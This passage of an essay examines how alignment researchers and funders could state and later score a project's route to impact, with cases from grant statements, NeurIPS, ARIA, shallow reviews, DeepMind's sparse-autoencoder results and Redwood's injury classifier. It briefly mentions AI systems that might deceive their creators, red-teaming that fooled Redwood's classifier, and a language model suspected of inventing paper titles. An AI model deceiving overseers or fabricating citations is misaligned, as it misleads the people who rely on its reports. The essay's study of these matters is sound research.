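Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, interviewed academics in the UK and Australia about how they wrote such statements. Interviewees described exaggerating the likely impact of their work and saw this as part of competing for money. The interviews show that some applicants treated the section as a sales pitch, as one would expect when nobody compares the claims with the results. They don't show how common exaggeration was, and applicants may have exaggerated the scientific importance of their proposals just as much.

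The councils had a reasonable defence, which was that they wanted applicants to plan activities, such as working with a company or a hospital, and did not expect them to predict their impact. Applicants could ask for money for these activities. If the activities went ahead and were useful, an inflated forecast in the same section may have done little damage. An alignment funder could take the same view and pay for a month of work with a developer's auditors without caring much about the stated odds. It would then have a record of what the team did for its audience, but no test of whether the planned route to impact was right.

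The US National Science Foundation has a similar requirement. It judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit. According to Prunkl and colleagues, some scientists welcome this because it makes them think about the effects of their work, while others find it confusing, burdensome or inappropriate, and complain that many of the impact statements are poor.

Asking directly about risks does not necessarily produce better answers. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which a UK research council asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or social risks of their projects. Very few discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters like laboratory safety. In interviews, they said nobody had told them how to assess wider impacts and they felt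 "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Many alignment researchers would probably have the same trouble describing how a company decides to release a model, so a sponsor who knows how that happens could help them more than a longer form would.

UK Research and Innovation, the body that now oversees the councils, dropped the separate section in 2020. According to Prunkl and colleagues, it wanted researchers to build impact into the whole proposal rather than treat it as an extra. This was a criticism of the format and doesn't show that the funder had lost interest in impact or judged the statements false.

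AISI's form follows the newer approach, making impact one of the criteria but giving it no separate field in the first stage. This probably discourages boilerplate. But years later, a reviewer has to piece together the route to impact from sentences scattered through the proposal, and the author can fairly say that some of them were only background. A funder that wants to review its grants could ask applicants to discuss impact throughout and also to list the links in that route in one place.

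### Broader impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every submitted paper to discuss the work's broader impact, including ethical aspects and future effects on society, both good and bad. Authors could write that the question did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement.

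Reviewers could flag ethical concerns separately. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, the programme chairs sent it to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers went to the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. So the process affected a few papers, but we can't tell from these figures whether writing a statement changed anyone's research.

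Prunkl and colleagues give several reasons such a rule could be worthwhile. Researchers understand the limits of their own methods and can warn others about them early. Policymakers could use the statements to see where researchers agree or disagree about a risk. And young researchers who have to think about consequences for every paper may later choose different projects. Prunkl and colleagues also worry about uninformative or misleading statements, and about readers who feel reassured because somebody has filled in the section. Asking computer scientists to predict effects on society in a few paragraphs might also suggest that the task is easy.

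*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the 2020 statements. It found concerns ranging from bias and privacy to jobs and the environment, and compared how specific and how certain authors were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference. Its main lessons were that authors need suitable incentives and clear guidance, and that organisers should be open about the process.

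These studies were possible because the statements were public. Nobody can study the routes to impact in most grant applications this way, which is a strong argument for publishing them, even if few people read any particular one.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist takes less time and makes it obvious when an author has skipped the question. But a ticked box gives later readers nothing to compare with what happened unless the paper properly discusses those effects.

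Both versions of the rule apply late in a project, when authors already know their results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported the 2020 rule but warned that researchers should think about impact before a project starts and "not construct these perspectives after the fact". Applicants write a grant application before the project starts, so a funder could get more out of the same questions than a conference can.

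### Telling persuasion from a checkable claim

One quick way for a reviewer to look for a sign that an applicant expected a claim to be checked is to see whether it would still fit if another project's name were swapped in. In its summary of one project, AISI writes that the work "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems". This would fit dozens of other projects, and it is hard to think of an event in the next few years that would prove it wrong. That's fine in a short public description, but in an application it would give a reviewer nothing to check. Claims that use verbs such as "inform", "support" and "contribute to" often have the same problem.

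Precise numbers can be misleading. A team might promise two papers, a software library and a workshop for 40 people by September 2027. A stranger could check every item, but the team controls nearly all of them, and they could all happen without anyone using the work. The reader should look for at least one event that depends on someone outside the team and happens after the research ends.

Reviewers can also look for admissions that a salesperson would leave out, such as a low probability for an important link, a rival method that may turn out to be better, or a developer that said no. Such an admission is more convincing if it changes the plan, for example if the team will stop when the rival method does better in the pilot test.

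Letters of support deserve the same scrutiny. A developer's head of testing who writes that the project is exciting and addresses an important need has promised nothing. A much more useful letter would commit the company to giving the method two days in an audit in spring 2028 if the method finds at least 45 of the 60 planted flaws. Few companies will sign such a letter before the research begins, and if all five refuse, the team should lower its probability for the third link before it applies.

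## Public agenda documents and how they are amended

Outsiders seldom see grant applications, but many alignment researchers and a few funders publish agendas describing what they plan to work on over the next few years and why. An agenda can serve as a registered statement if it has a date, observables, a text that its author can't quietly change, and amendments that leave the old version readable. Most agendas cover a much longer period than a single project, so their authors will almost certainly want to amend them.

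### Where to file a statement

The easiest place to state a project's route to impact publicly is a forum post, which is how the non-profit Redwood Research announced a project in 2021. People who know the field read such posts, and their objections stay on the same page as the claims. But a team can usually edit its post later, so it should save a copy in a public web archive on the day it publishes.

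The Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where scientists file preregistrations, keeps a time-stamped copy of each one that the author can't edit. Navaie registered the protocol for his survey of alignment papers on OSF and says he will log any departures from it there. A team could file its statement on OSF and link to it from a forum post, since few alignment researchers are likely to come across the entry otherwise.

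| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Knowledgeable readers object in public | The author can edit it |
| OSF entry | The author can't alter the dated copy | Few people in the field will see it |
| Funder's programme thesis | The funder commits money to it | It covers many projects, so it may not show which one failed |
| Sealed or hashed text | The content stays secret until an agreed date | Nobody outside can criticise the plan before work starts |

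Sealing a statement is useful when it describes a dangerous method or names a company that spoke in confidence. The team can give a copy to someone it trusts, or publish a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the text. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so when the team releases the text, anyone can rerun the program to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

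A hash does not protect a secret that people can guess. If readers know everything in a statement except which of five developers the team has approached and the probability it gave, in whole percentages from 1 to 99, there are only 495 possibilities, and a laptop could try them all in under a second. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it.

A team could also seal many statements and open only the one that came true. As with unregistered routes, the more it seals, the more likely one is to come true by luck. Sealed statements therefore need a numbered public list and a date on which the team must open them all.

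Navaie's proposed rules for withholding research materials could also apply to a route to impact. The team's leader, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert would decide together what to withhold. They would then publish the categories of material withheld, their own names, and a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Most of a route to impact is probably harmless to publish, so a team could release the links, dates and probabilities and withhold only the names or technical details.

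### Rules for amendments

A team that could never amend its statement would end up working towards events that no longer matter. Five rules let it change course without hiding what it first expected:

1. Give every version a number and a date, and keep all versions in one place.
2. Put the old wording next to the new wording, and give the reason for the change.
3. Say what results the team had seen when it made the change.
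4. Keep the number of a dropped link, and never give that number to a new one.
5. Score the original version as well as the latest one.

Suppose the first two links of the invented project on hidden flaws hold, but in March 2028 two of the five named developers stop admitting outside auditors. The team replaces them with two others, moves the deadline for the third link from June to December, and raises its probability for that link from 30% to 40%. A developer then uses the method in October. The reviewer records that the original link failed and the amended one held. The squared errors are 0.09 for the original forecast and 0.36 for the amended one, so the first was more accurate.

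The third rule matters because an amendment does little harm if the team makes it before learning anything about the outcome, but replacing a route because it has failed weakens the evidence from any later success. A team that replaces its route four times for this reason, and claims success if any version works, is in the same position as one that registered five routes at the start. Its success is much weaker evidence than success on a single registered route.

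### Wentworth's plan and Byrnes's yearly reviews

In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth argues that researchers don't understand what an agent is, or what it means for one to have goals, well enough to know whether an experiment brings them closer to safe AI. He compares working without that understanding to trying to reach the moon by extending the range of gliders. He proposes answering those questions first and then building an AI that correctly learns human values.

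Wentworth starts with abstraction, the way a mind summarises physical detail with a concept such as "tree". If researchers had a reliable instrument for measuring abstractions, they could test quantitatively whether a trained model has a concept of trees or of human values. He compares the effect of such an instrument to that of the thermometer on the study of heat. His next goal was to explain why evolved and trained systems tend to consist of separate modules.

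| Forecast in 2021 | Due | Could a reader score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions are ready to demonstrate | First half of 2022 | Partly, because he doesn't say what the demonstration would have to show |
| Engineers apply the algorithms to interpretability | No date | Only a success |
| The field gets a general roadmap and set of tools | About 2026 | Only roughly, because readers may disagree about what counts |
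| The whole plan works in time (better than 50%) | Before AGI, with a median of 10 to 15 years | Not for many years, if ever |

Wentworth is unusually open about his dates and his confidence, but he qualifies his forecasts in ways that make them harder to refute. He describes the first as what he expects or hopes, and gives it no probability. For the third, he expects at minimum to have a workable paradigm, whether or not anyone else adopts it, and an outsider would find that minimum hard to test. His better-than-even odds also include routes he hasn't described. That may well reflect what he believed, but both of the routes he does describe could fail without refuting the plan.

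His clearest commitment is that if AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop working on fundamentals and build something with the best understanding available. He thinks building it would take less than a year, and the remaining time allows for delays. Readers could check whether he follows this rule as long as he keeps publishing his estimate of how long remains until AGI.

An outside index of safety agendas from 2023 gives a little evidence about the first forecast, made two years earlier. Its lead author, Gavin, guesses that two people were working full-time on Wentworth's hypothesis that many kinds of mind arrive at the same abstractions. He describes their route as building tools to check the hypothesis and then running the experiments. This suggests that the main question was still open well after the first half of 2022, but it doesn't show whether any algorithm had been ready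 to demonstrate. Wentworth has also written yearly updates. Such updates are easiest to score when the author copies the previous forecasts word for word and puts a result beside each one.

Steven Byrnes also reports every year. He studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts and hopes that developers could build something similar into AGI. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), he linked to a post called "My AGI safety research—2024 review, '25 plans". Putting the review and the plans in one post is a good format because readers can compare the plans in one post with the review in the next. They can also notice more easily if a plan disappears without explanation, although Byrnes is still assessing his own work.

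Byrnes's route to impact is harder to score than his yearly output. As Gavin quotes it, the route is to understand human social instincts "and then maybe adapt some aspects of those for AGIs". At the end of a year, a reader could check whether Byrnes had proposed a mechanism for a particular instinct and whether neuroscientists could test it. To score the rest, a reader would need to know which developer might use the mechanism in training and what Byrnes would expect to see if it worked. One person at an early stage can reasonably not know this yet, and "maybe" is at least honest, but a probability would be more useful.

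### ARIA's programme thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of ambitious research, publishes a thesis for each of its programmes. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) presents the second version of one such thesis. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, so ARIA rewrote its route to impact with about a year and a half left.

| | Version 1 (early 2024) | Version 2 (May 2026) |
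|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that advanced AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees | Use AI to make mathematical verification far faster and more widely applicable |
| Wider effect | A consensus that powerful AI should only operate through verifiable "gatekeepers" | A society that is more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity |
| Technical areas | 1. Scaffolding; 2. Machine learning; 3. Applications | 1. Tooling; 2. Applications |
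| Use of £18 million | Fine-tuning machine learning models | Tooling |

Ammann gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine learning area and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. An international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely to form in time. This is one of the better public examples of an amendment because the new thesis links to the original, and a reader can see what ARIA dropped, why, and how much money it moved.

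The reader still can't score the first version properly from this account. Ammann doesn't say when ARIA had expected the consensus, how likely it had thought it was, or what would have counted as one. She also doesn't report how far the programme got with each of the first version's aims. A reviewer could record that ARIA dropped the route through consensus because an assumption about the outside world had weakened, but could not tell whether choosing that route had been reasonable.

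A smaller problem is that the numbering changed, so "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in version 1 but applications in version 2. Ammann explains this in an appendix, but someone who reads an old progress report without the appendix could easily credit the wrong part of the programme.

Version 2 describes three kinds of impact. The direct kind, which Ammann calls the most measurable, is verified software and other systems that real users can compare with what they have now. The second is that researchers and companies build on the programme's open-source tools after it ends. The third is that successful examples change what engineers, regulators and safety researchers believe is possible. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after 2027, so a review on the closing date would miss most of the benefit ARIA hopes for.

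ARIA currently looks for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year "in mature deployment". That may be a sensible way to choose what to fund, but it sets no date by which a project could fail the test. ARIA could make the later effects checkable by naming a few events with deadlines, such as three companies with no ARIA grant releasing products that rely on the tools by the end of 2029.

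Ammann also plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. Keeping a fixed target would probably be worse, since one set in 2024 might be trivial by 2027. But if AI makes verification much easier for everyone, the programme's tools may appear to have succeeded when they made little difference. Each revised target therefore needs a new baseline, such as what the best general-purpose AI models can verify without ARIA's tools.

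### When outsiders write the statement

Many organisations have no public agenda to score. Robert, a software engineer on the team that runs the forum LessWrong, complained that, with some exceptions, alignment organisations describe neither what they see as the core problems nor their theory of change. Somebody who wants to help but can't judge the research then has to rely on another person's opinion, and a mistake can spread when many people do this. Robert decided to support the field in general instead, but he warns that this adds a step between the work and its impact, which makes it easier to believe you are doing something useful even if you aren't.

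Since 2023, a series of "shallow reviews" has partly filled the gap. Gavin started them because older maps of the field were out of date and researchers had no shared record of what others had abandoned, or why. A typical entry summarises an agenda and gives its theory of change, the people involved, an estimate of their number, recent outputs and published criticism. The reviewers use public documents where they can, but often write the theory of change themselves if nobody has stated one.

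The biggest group in the 2023 review trains models by adjusting their outputs towards what people want. Gavin estimates that about 1,000 people do this work, mostly at large companies. His "steelman" of their route, the strongest version he can construct, is that developers notice when a model exploits flaws in its training and correct for this. He says he hasn't seen any of the organisations or people he names state that route.

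*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls its version of the same route "imputed" and replaces the steelman with a list of assumptions, such as that useful capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a similar list but begins it with the idea that language models don't seem very dangerous. These changes are not evidence that the companies amended their plans. No company will have broken a commitment if one of the assumptions turns out to be false, though the reviewers will have learned something about their own reading of the field.

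The reviewers also work quickly, spending about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. Gavin expected the 2023 review to contain more than ten inaccurate claims, and the 2024 review omitted Byrnes until he pointed this out. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a member of one group reported that the three papers listed for the group had the right links but invented titles, and that a listed critique didn't seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. Anyone who wants to hold a team to its entry should first ask the team to confirm it.

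In the 2024 review, the short entry for a group that studies how neural networks learn gives a route that ends when "someone else uses this work to do something safety related". This may be accurate, as the group is mainly interested in biology. But the entry doesn't say who that someone is, so nobody could show that the route had failed. In the 2023 edition, a group working on game theory for AI submitted a criticism of itself that few grant applicants would volunteer: "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

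Arb Research lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", although Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has published his personal views. Google DeepMind has a long document on its approach, and Anthropic has several shorter ones. A company may have a practical reason for not publishing an agenda. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If this is true, a single company-wide agenda would describe the company's public relations better than its research, and separate statements for each project would be more informative.

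### DeepMind's change of mind about sparse autoencoders

The 2024 review recorded what people expected from *sparse autoencoders*, a popular interpretability method, a few months before one of the leading teams gave it lower priority. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Ideally, each feature matches a concept people understand. Researchers hoped to use the method to identify deception and other misbehaviour inside a model. The reviewers estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on the method full-time, with money from nearly every major funder.

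The same entry lists articles that had already argued that the method's features depend heavily on the data used to train the autoencoder, and that a basic assumption about how models store concepts could be wrong. Researchers had no list of a model's true features to compare with, so they found it hard to tell how good the method's features were. One way around this was to test whether the features helped with a practical task.

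Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The baseline was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. One might expect a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

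The linear probe did better than the sparse autoencoders, even after training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half of the gap. The probe also needed far fewer resources. The team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it had found them fairly helpful for spotting problems in datasets.

Critics replied that the title overstated what the test showed about the method. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers have to know what they are looking for, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to check. Harmful intent is a known target, which suits the probe. Another objection is that even a perfect set of features might not produce a better classifier, since a probe can use the same information without separating it into concepts. Both objections seem fair, but they support a narrower route to impact than the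 one in the 2024 review. Deception is also a known target, so a developer who wants to detect it will compare the autoencoder with a probe.

The entry in the 2024 review gave no baseline or date, so a reader could not have told from it in advance what would count as failure. One more sentence would have been enough: "By March 2025, a classifier built on sparse autoencoders recognises unfamiliar harmful prompts better than a linear probe does, or we move most of our effort elsewhere." The DeepMind team did roughly what that sentence would have required. Its post also resembles a good amendment, because it gives the original hope, the result and the new priority in one dated document.

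Many interpretability researchers now describe a different route. According to the website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, "pragmatic interpretability" applies light tools such as probes to concrete safety problems and uses proxy tasks for feedback, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The DeepMind team has since added rules for how its members explore new ideas. The pragmatic route should be easier to score, since researchers can check whether a monitoring tool beats the alternatives on a given task. It still leaves open whether a developer will use the tool and how well success on the proxy task predicts success on the real problem.

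### Two proposals that leave impact out

Two proposals from 2026 would make alignment research easier to check, but neither asks authors to register a route to impact. One of them, Navaie's code, asks researchers to preregister their hypotheses because advanced AI systems may behave deceptively, and he thinks only continuous outside audits can reliably expose their hidden failures. He also wants researchers to preregister their analysis plans, to "block post hoc spin". An exaggerated safety claim is especially dangerous in this field because it may lead somebody to release a system that could cause a catastrophe.

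Claims with higher stakes must meet stricter requirements. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure needs an independent replication or an adversarial test. If someone uses a claim to justify releasing a system, all eight principles apply, unless there is a documented reason to withhold dangerous information.

Navaie limits the code to evidence because he doesn't think any finite set of tests can certify a general-purpose AI system as safe. He aims for *auditability*, meaning an outsider can reconstruct a claim, dispute it and see when it needs updating. A preregistered experiment can meet this standard much sooner than a route to impact can.

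Navaie tried out the scoring on eight influential alignment papers, giving each principle 0, 1 or 2 points. Papers in all four research areas averaged 1 for decision relevance, so they partly explained which decisions their results should inform. They averaged 0 for full reporting, which includes null results and conflicts of interest. A second person scored only three of the papers, and Navaie treats the exercise as a test of the scoring system. He also says that nobody knows yet whether papers with higher scores lead to better outcomes. Registered routes to impact could help answer this, because they would provide dated outcomes to compare with the scores.

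He expects few laboratories to adopt the code on their own, since they would take on a burden that their competitors avoided. He therefore suggests that conferences, funders or regulators require it. Registered routes have the same problem, because a team that publishes a 9% chance of adoption looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, unless a funder asks both for a number.

The other proposal is for a peer-reviewed journal of alignment research, which will begin with foundational and theoretical work. Its organisers want reviewers to judge whether a paper is sound and whether it deepens understanding. They don't think a journal should have much confidence in its ability to assess a paper's long-term effects, although they plan an ethics review for immediate and demonstrable harm.

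A reader asked whether the journal might accept papers based on their experimental design, before the results are known. One organiser replied that this was probably a low priority. He expected conceptual work to suffer less from publication bias than psychology does, and compared the idea to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. He also asked anyone who thought the alignment literature had a serious publication bias problem to provide evidence.

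The organisers' caution makes sense for deciding what to publish, since a correct theorem shouldn't be rejected because a reviewer doubts that a developer will need it in 2035. But a journal could print the authors' route to impact, with dates and probabilities, without endorsing it or using it to choose papers. The organisers already plan to publish a short guide by the reviewers with each accepted paper, covering its audience, contribution and limits. The authors could add a few lines about who they expect to act on the result, and by when. Although it would be too late to register the research itself, they could usually still predict what other people will do with it.

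## Reviewing the finished project against its statement

When the invented project on hidden flaws ends in September 2027, the team will have a paper, some code, 120 test models and the statement it wrote nine months earlier. In a *post-project review*, somebody compares what the project did with what the statement predicted. If the team chose its observables well, most of the work is checking whether specified events happened by specified dates, which should take a few days.

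### The procedure

1. Set the review dates when writing the statement.
2. Choose a reviewer who neither worked on the project nor recommended it for funding.
3. Mark each link as held, failed, untested or not yet due. Use the original wording first, then mark any amended links.
4. Make a separate list of *unplanned outcomes*, the benefits and harms that the statement did not name.
5. Ask what would have happened without the project.
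6. Publish the marks, the evidence for them and the team's reply.

The invented team needs two review dates. The first is in October 2027, once the first two links are due and while the researchers still remember why they made their decisions. The second is in January 2029, once the last link is due. If the team could choose the date later, it might wait for good news before asking for a review.

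The reviewer should look up the evidence before reading the team's account, then show the team a draft of the review so that its members can correct mistakes. If a link is important and the evidence for it is unclear, a second person can mark it without seeing the first mark. When the two marks differ, it is usually because the team worded the observable badly, which is also worth reporting.

A disappointed team will want to mark a failed link "untested", so that term needs a strict definition. A link is untested if an earlier link failed, or if the situation it depends on never arose, for example because the audited model had no hidden flaw. If the method worked and developers could have used it but didn't, the adoption link failed, even if their reasons had nothing to do with the team.

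### Finding out what caused an event

A link can hold even if the project made no difference. For example, a developer might run the method in an audit and then restrict the model, but have planned the restriction a month earlier for legal reasons. People who evaluate aid programmes and public policies often face this problem, and three of their methods are useful here.

John Mayne developed *contribution analysis* for programmes where an experiment is impractical. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, argues that evaluators can still get reasonable evidence by verifying the programme's theory of change and considering other factors that may have influenced the outcome. In the full ILAC brief, *Contribution Analysis*, he complains that evaluators often report results without discussing whether the programme caused them. In his six-step method, the evaluator states the cause-and-effect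 question, writes out the theory of change and rival explanations, gathers evidence, drafts an account of what the programme contributed, looks for more evidence where the account is weak, and revises it.

The list of rival explanations is the most useful part of a contribution analysis for a post-project review. If a developer restricted its model, the reviewer would ask whether another test had found the same flaw, whether a regulator had intervened, and whether the release was already running late. The analysis also helps when a link in the route to impact fails because, as BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* explains, it can show why expected results did not occur and what part other factors played.

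BetterEvaluation presents contribution analysis as a loop, in which the evaluator can return from the final step and revise the theory of change. This makes sense for someone who wants to understand a programme, but it is risky for a registered statement, because a route adjusted to fit the evidence is no longer a prediction. The reviewer should therefore finish marking the original links before revising anything. Evaluators also use the method in quite different ways. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, this has created uncertainty about what the method involves and which claims it can support.

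*Process tracing* adds a way to judge how strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim. Political scientists use it to explain single events, such as the outbreak of a war, by asking what traces a proposed cause would have left and how likely those traces would be if something else had been responsible. In a *hoop test*, the evidence should be there if the claim is true, so its absence counts heavily against the claim. In a *smoking-gun test*, the evidence would be very surprising if the claim were false, so finding it nearly confirms the claim, but not finding it is only weak evidence against it.

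The table applies both tests to the claim that a developer restricted a model because the method raised an alarm. The probabilities are illustrative, and the reviewer initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | 50% becomes, if found | 50% becomes, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the method raised its alarm before the developer decided on the restriction | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
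| Smoking gun: minutes of the release meeting give the alarm as the reason | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The reviewer should start with the dates because they are easy to check. A developer may refuse to share its minutes, but that is weak evidence of what they contain, because developers keep most such documents private regardless.

In *outcome harvesting*, the evaluator first uses documents and interviews to identify changes in what people or organisations do, then works backwards to determine whether the programme contributed to each one. For every change, the evaluator records who did what differently, when, and how the programme may have helped, and asks independent people who know the case to confirm the account. This method is good for finding unplanned outcomes, which the other two methods can easily miss because they start from a theory or a claim.

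But a determined search will nearly always find something, as the arithmetic of twenty routes showed. A reviewer can limit this problem by fixing the length of the search, say at one day, and contacting the same kinds of people for every project. The reviewer should also ask interviewees about harm, because a list that contains only benefits is more convincing if the reviewer also asked about harm.

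### Marking the invented project

Suppose the pilot test in April 2027 goes well enough for the project to continue. In September the method flags 48 of the 60 flawed test models and two of the 60 clean ones. The simple set of questions flags 41 of the flawed models, seven fewer than the method. After seeing this result, two of the five named developers decide the method isn't worth the trouble.

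| Part of the statement | October 2027 | January 2029 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1: flags at least 45 of 60 flawed models and at most 3 of 60 clean ones | Held | Held | 48 and 2, checked against the outside colleague's answers |
| Link 2: flags at least 12 more flawed models than the questions do | Failed | Failed | A lead of 7 |
| Added observable: an engineer at a named developer runs the method on an internal model by 31 December 2027 | Not yet due | Failed | Two developers declined and three did not reply |
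| Link 3: a developer uses the method in a release audit | Not yet due | Untested | Link 2 failed, and no developer used the method |
| Link 4: the method changes a release decision | Not yet due | Untested | No audit used it |
| Sign of harm: a developer skips another test because of a clean result | Not yet due | Untested | No developer had a result to rely on |

The team can accurately report in its paper that its method found more flaws than the questions did. The mark is still "failed", because the team had decided in advance that a lead of fewer than 12 flaws wouldn't be convincing. The reviewer can add that, by the team's earlier calculation, even a clearly better method would miss this target about 24% of the time. The method could therefore be good and have failed through bad luck, and someone might reasonably fund a larger test.

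The reviewer also finds an unplanned outcome. The team published its 120 test models, and two other groups have reused them. A university group used them to compare three detection methods, and a company used them to train new auditors. Emails and a published paper confirm both cases. The team's statement never mentioned reuse, so the team did not arrange it to satisfy the statement.

How much credit the project deserves for this reuse depends on what the two groups would have done otherwise. Suppose one researcher in the university group would have spent ten weeks building similar models, while the company would have used an older public set that was nearly as good. The project then saved about ten weeks of work, or around 9% of the roughly 117 weeks its three researchers put in over nine months. A funder should count that saving as a real benefit.

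The reuse of the test models is much weaker evidence that the project reduced risk. If other researchers reuse the test models published by 80% of useful projects and 50% of useless ones, the reuse would raise a 10% prior that the project is useful to only 15%. It doesn't change the mark on any link or earn the team credit for foresight. If the team thinks the models could matter more than the method did, it can register that route for its next project and name a decision it expects the university group's comparison to change.

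### Redwood Research's injury classifier

A Redwood Research project shows how hard it can be to mark links that nobody wrote down. In September 2021, Redwood announced that it was trying to stop a language model that wrote fan fiction from ever describing an injury. It was training a classifier to estimate how likely each proposed continuation was to include an injury. If the estimate was too high, the model would generate another continuation, repeating until one passed. Redwood's first goal was a classifier so good that no one could find prompts with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. It planned to then train a single model that avoided injuries without the filter. Readers were supposed to like the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

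Redwood Research chose the task as a small version of a later problem. A future system might be capable of killing everyone or deceiving its creators, and people might be able to recognise such behaviour only through a slow and expensive check. They would then need a cheap classifier that never mistook a dangerous action for a safe one. Redwood admitted that the later problem would bring new difficulties, but thought that its techniques could be early versions of the ones people would eventually use, or baselines for more sophisticated ideas. It also wanted humanity to be able to enforce worst-case guarantees on the most powerful systems at every stage of AI progress, and thought that researchers would have to start with current systems to be ready for later ones. Redwood thought that the project was probably about as valuable for the effort as some of the best applied alignment work elsewhere.

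Ziegler, Nix and colleagues published the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* in May 2022. They used *adversarial training*, in which people look for inputs that fool a model and developers then train the model on them. Contractors wrote 1,492 adversarial examples by hand, and the language model GPT-3 helped turn these into 12,514 paraphrases. Contractors produced another 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted important words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate of injury. To see what each kind of attack contributed, the team trained four classifiers on datasets of equal size. The baseline dataset had no adversarial examples, and each of the others added one more kind of example.

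Most of the reliability came from the very strict threshold the team set, rather than from adversarial training. The filter rejected more than half of the proposed continuations, but readers hardly noticed a loss of quality. With this threshold, even the baseline classifier reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, and the final classifier reduced it to 0.002%. On a random test set with 2,447 injuries, each classifier missed two. Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to fool on purpose. After it, contractors with the tool took about twice as long to find each failure.

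The paper appeared at NeurIPS, and its abstract reported that adversarial training significantly increased robustness to the attacks the team had trained on. This was accurate, but a much smaller achievement than a classifier nobody could beat. Four months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reported that the organisation had fallen well short of its target. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of failures in random samples or removed the most blatant failures. In about 40 minutes with the attack tools, one researcher had written a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

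Redwood Research did not think it had shown that adversarial training doesn't work, either, since better choices might have led to a better result. The classifiers were small and had failed to learn much from the adversarial examples. Contractors had mostly produced borderline cases, because Redwood had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible and had not rewarded them for writing obvious injuries. Redwood had also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final tools, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks.

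The review also corrected two earlier impressions. In an informal trial with one contractor, the tool had seemed to make attacks ten times faster, but in a later comparison it only doubled the speed for weak examples. Redwood also said the tone of its original post about the results had been too positive, and added a notice to that post.

### Comparing the three documents

A reviewer has to extract the links from the announcement because it is not a registered statement. The last column shows the marks that seem fair on the evidence from 2022.

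| Link | September 2021 announcement | May 2022 paper | September 2022 review | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find a prompt that makes the filter fail | The first goal | Contractors find failures half as fast | A blatant failure in about 40 minutes | Failed |
| The stories stay about as good | Readers prefer the filtered version about half the time | 49.4% for the final classifier | Not discussed | Held |
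| A single model avoids injuries without a filter | The second step | The team worked only on the classifier | Redwood thinks such a model would have been a better test | Untested |
| High reliability requires new techniques | Hoped for, without a target | New attack tools, but a strict threshold does most of the work | Redwood still presumes that success would have needed new techniques | Too vague |
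| Later researchers use the techniques on powerful systems | Plausible, with no date or user | Hope for follow-up work | Less progress than hoped, but useful experience | Too vague |

The project would fail on the first link under almost any reading of "no one", since Redwood's own contractors kept finding examples. For random prompts, the mark depends on a reliability target that Redwood never set. Redwood measured reliability in "nines", where four nines means that at least 99.99% of outputs are safe, and wrote that it wanted "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". The baseline classifier would have met a target of four nines before any adversarial training. If the target had been five, even the final classifier's estimated failure rate would have been about twice the limit, though its 95% interval ran from zero to more than five times the limit. To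 show five nines with 95% confidence, the team would have needed about 300,000 random outputs without a failure.

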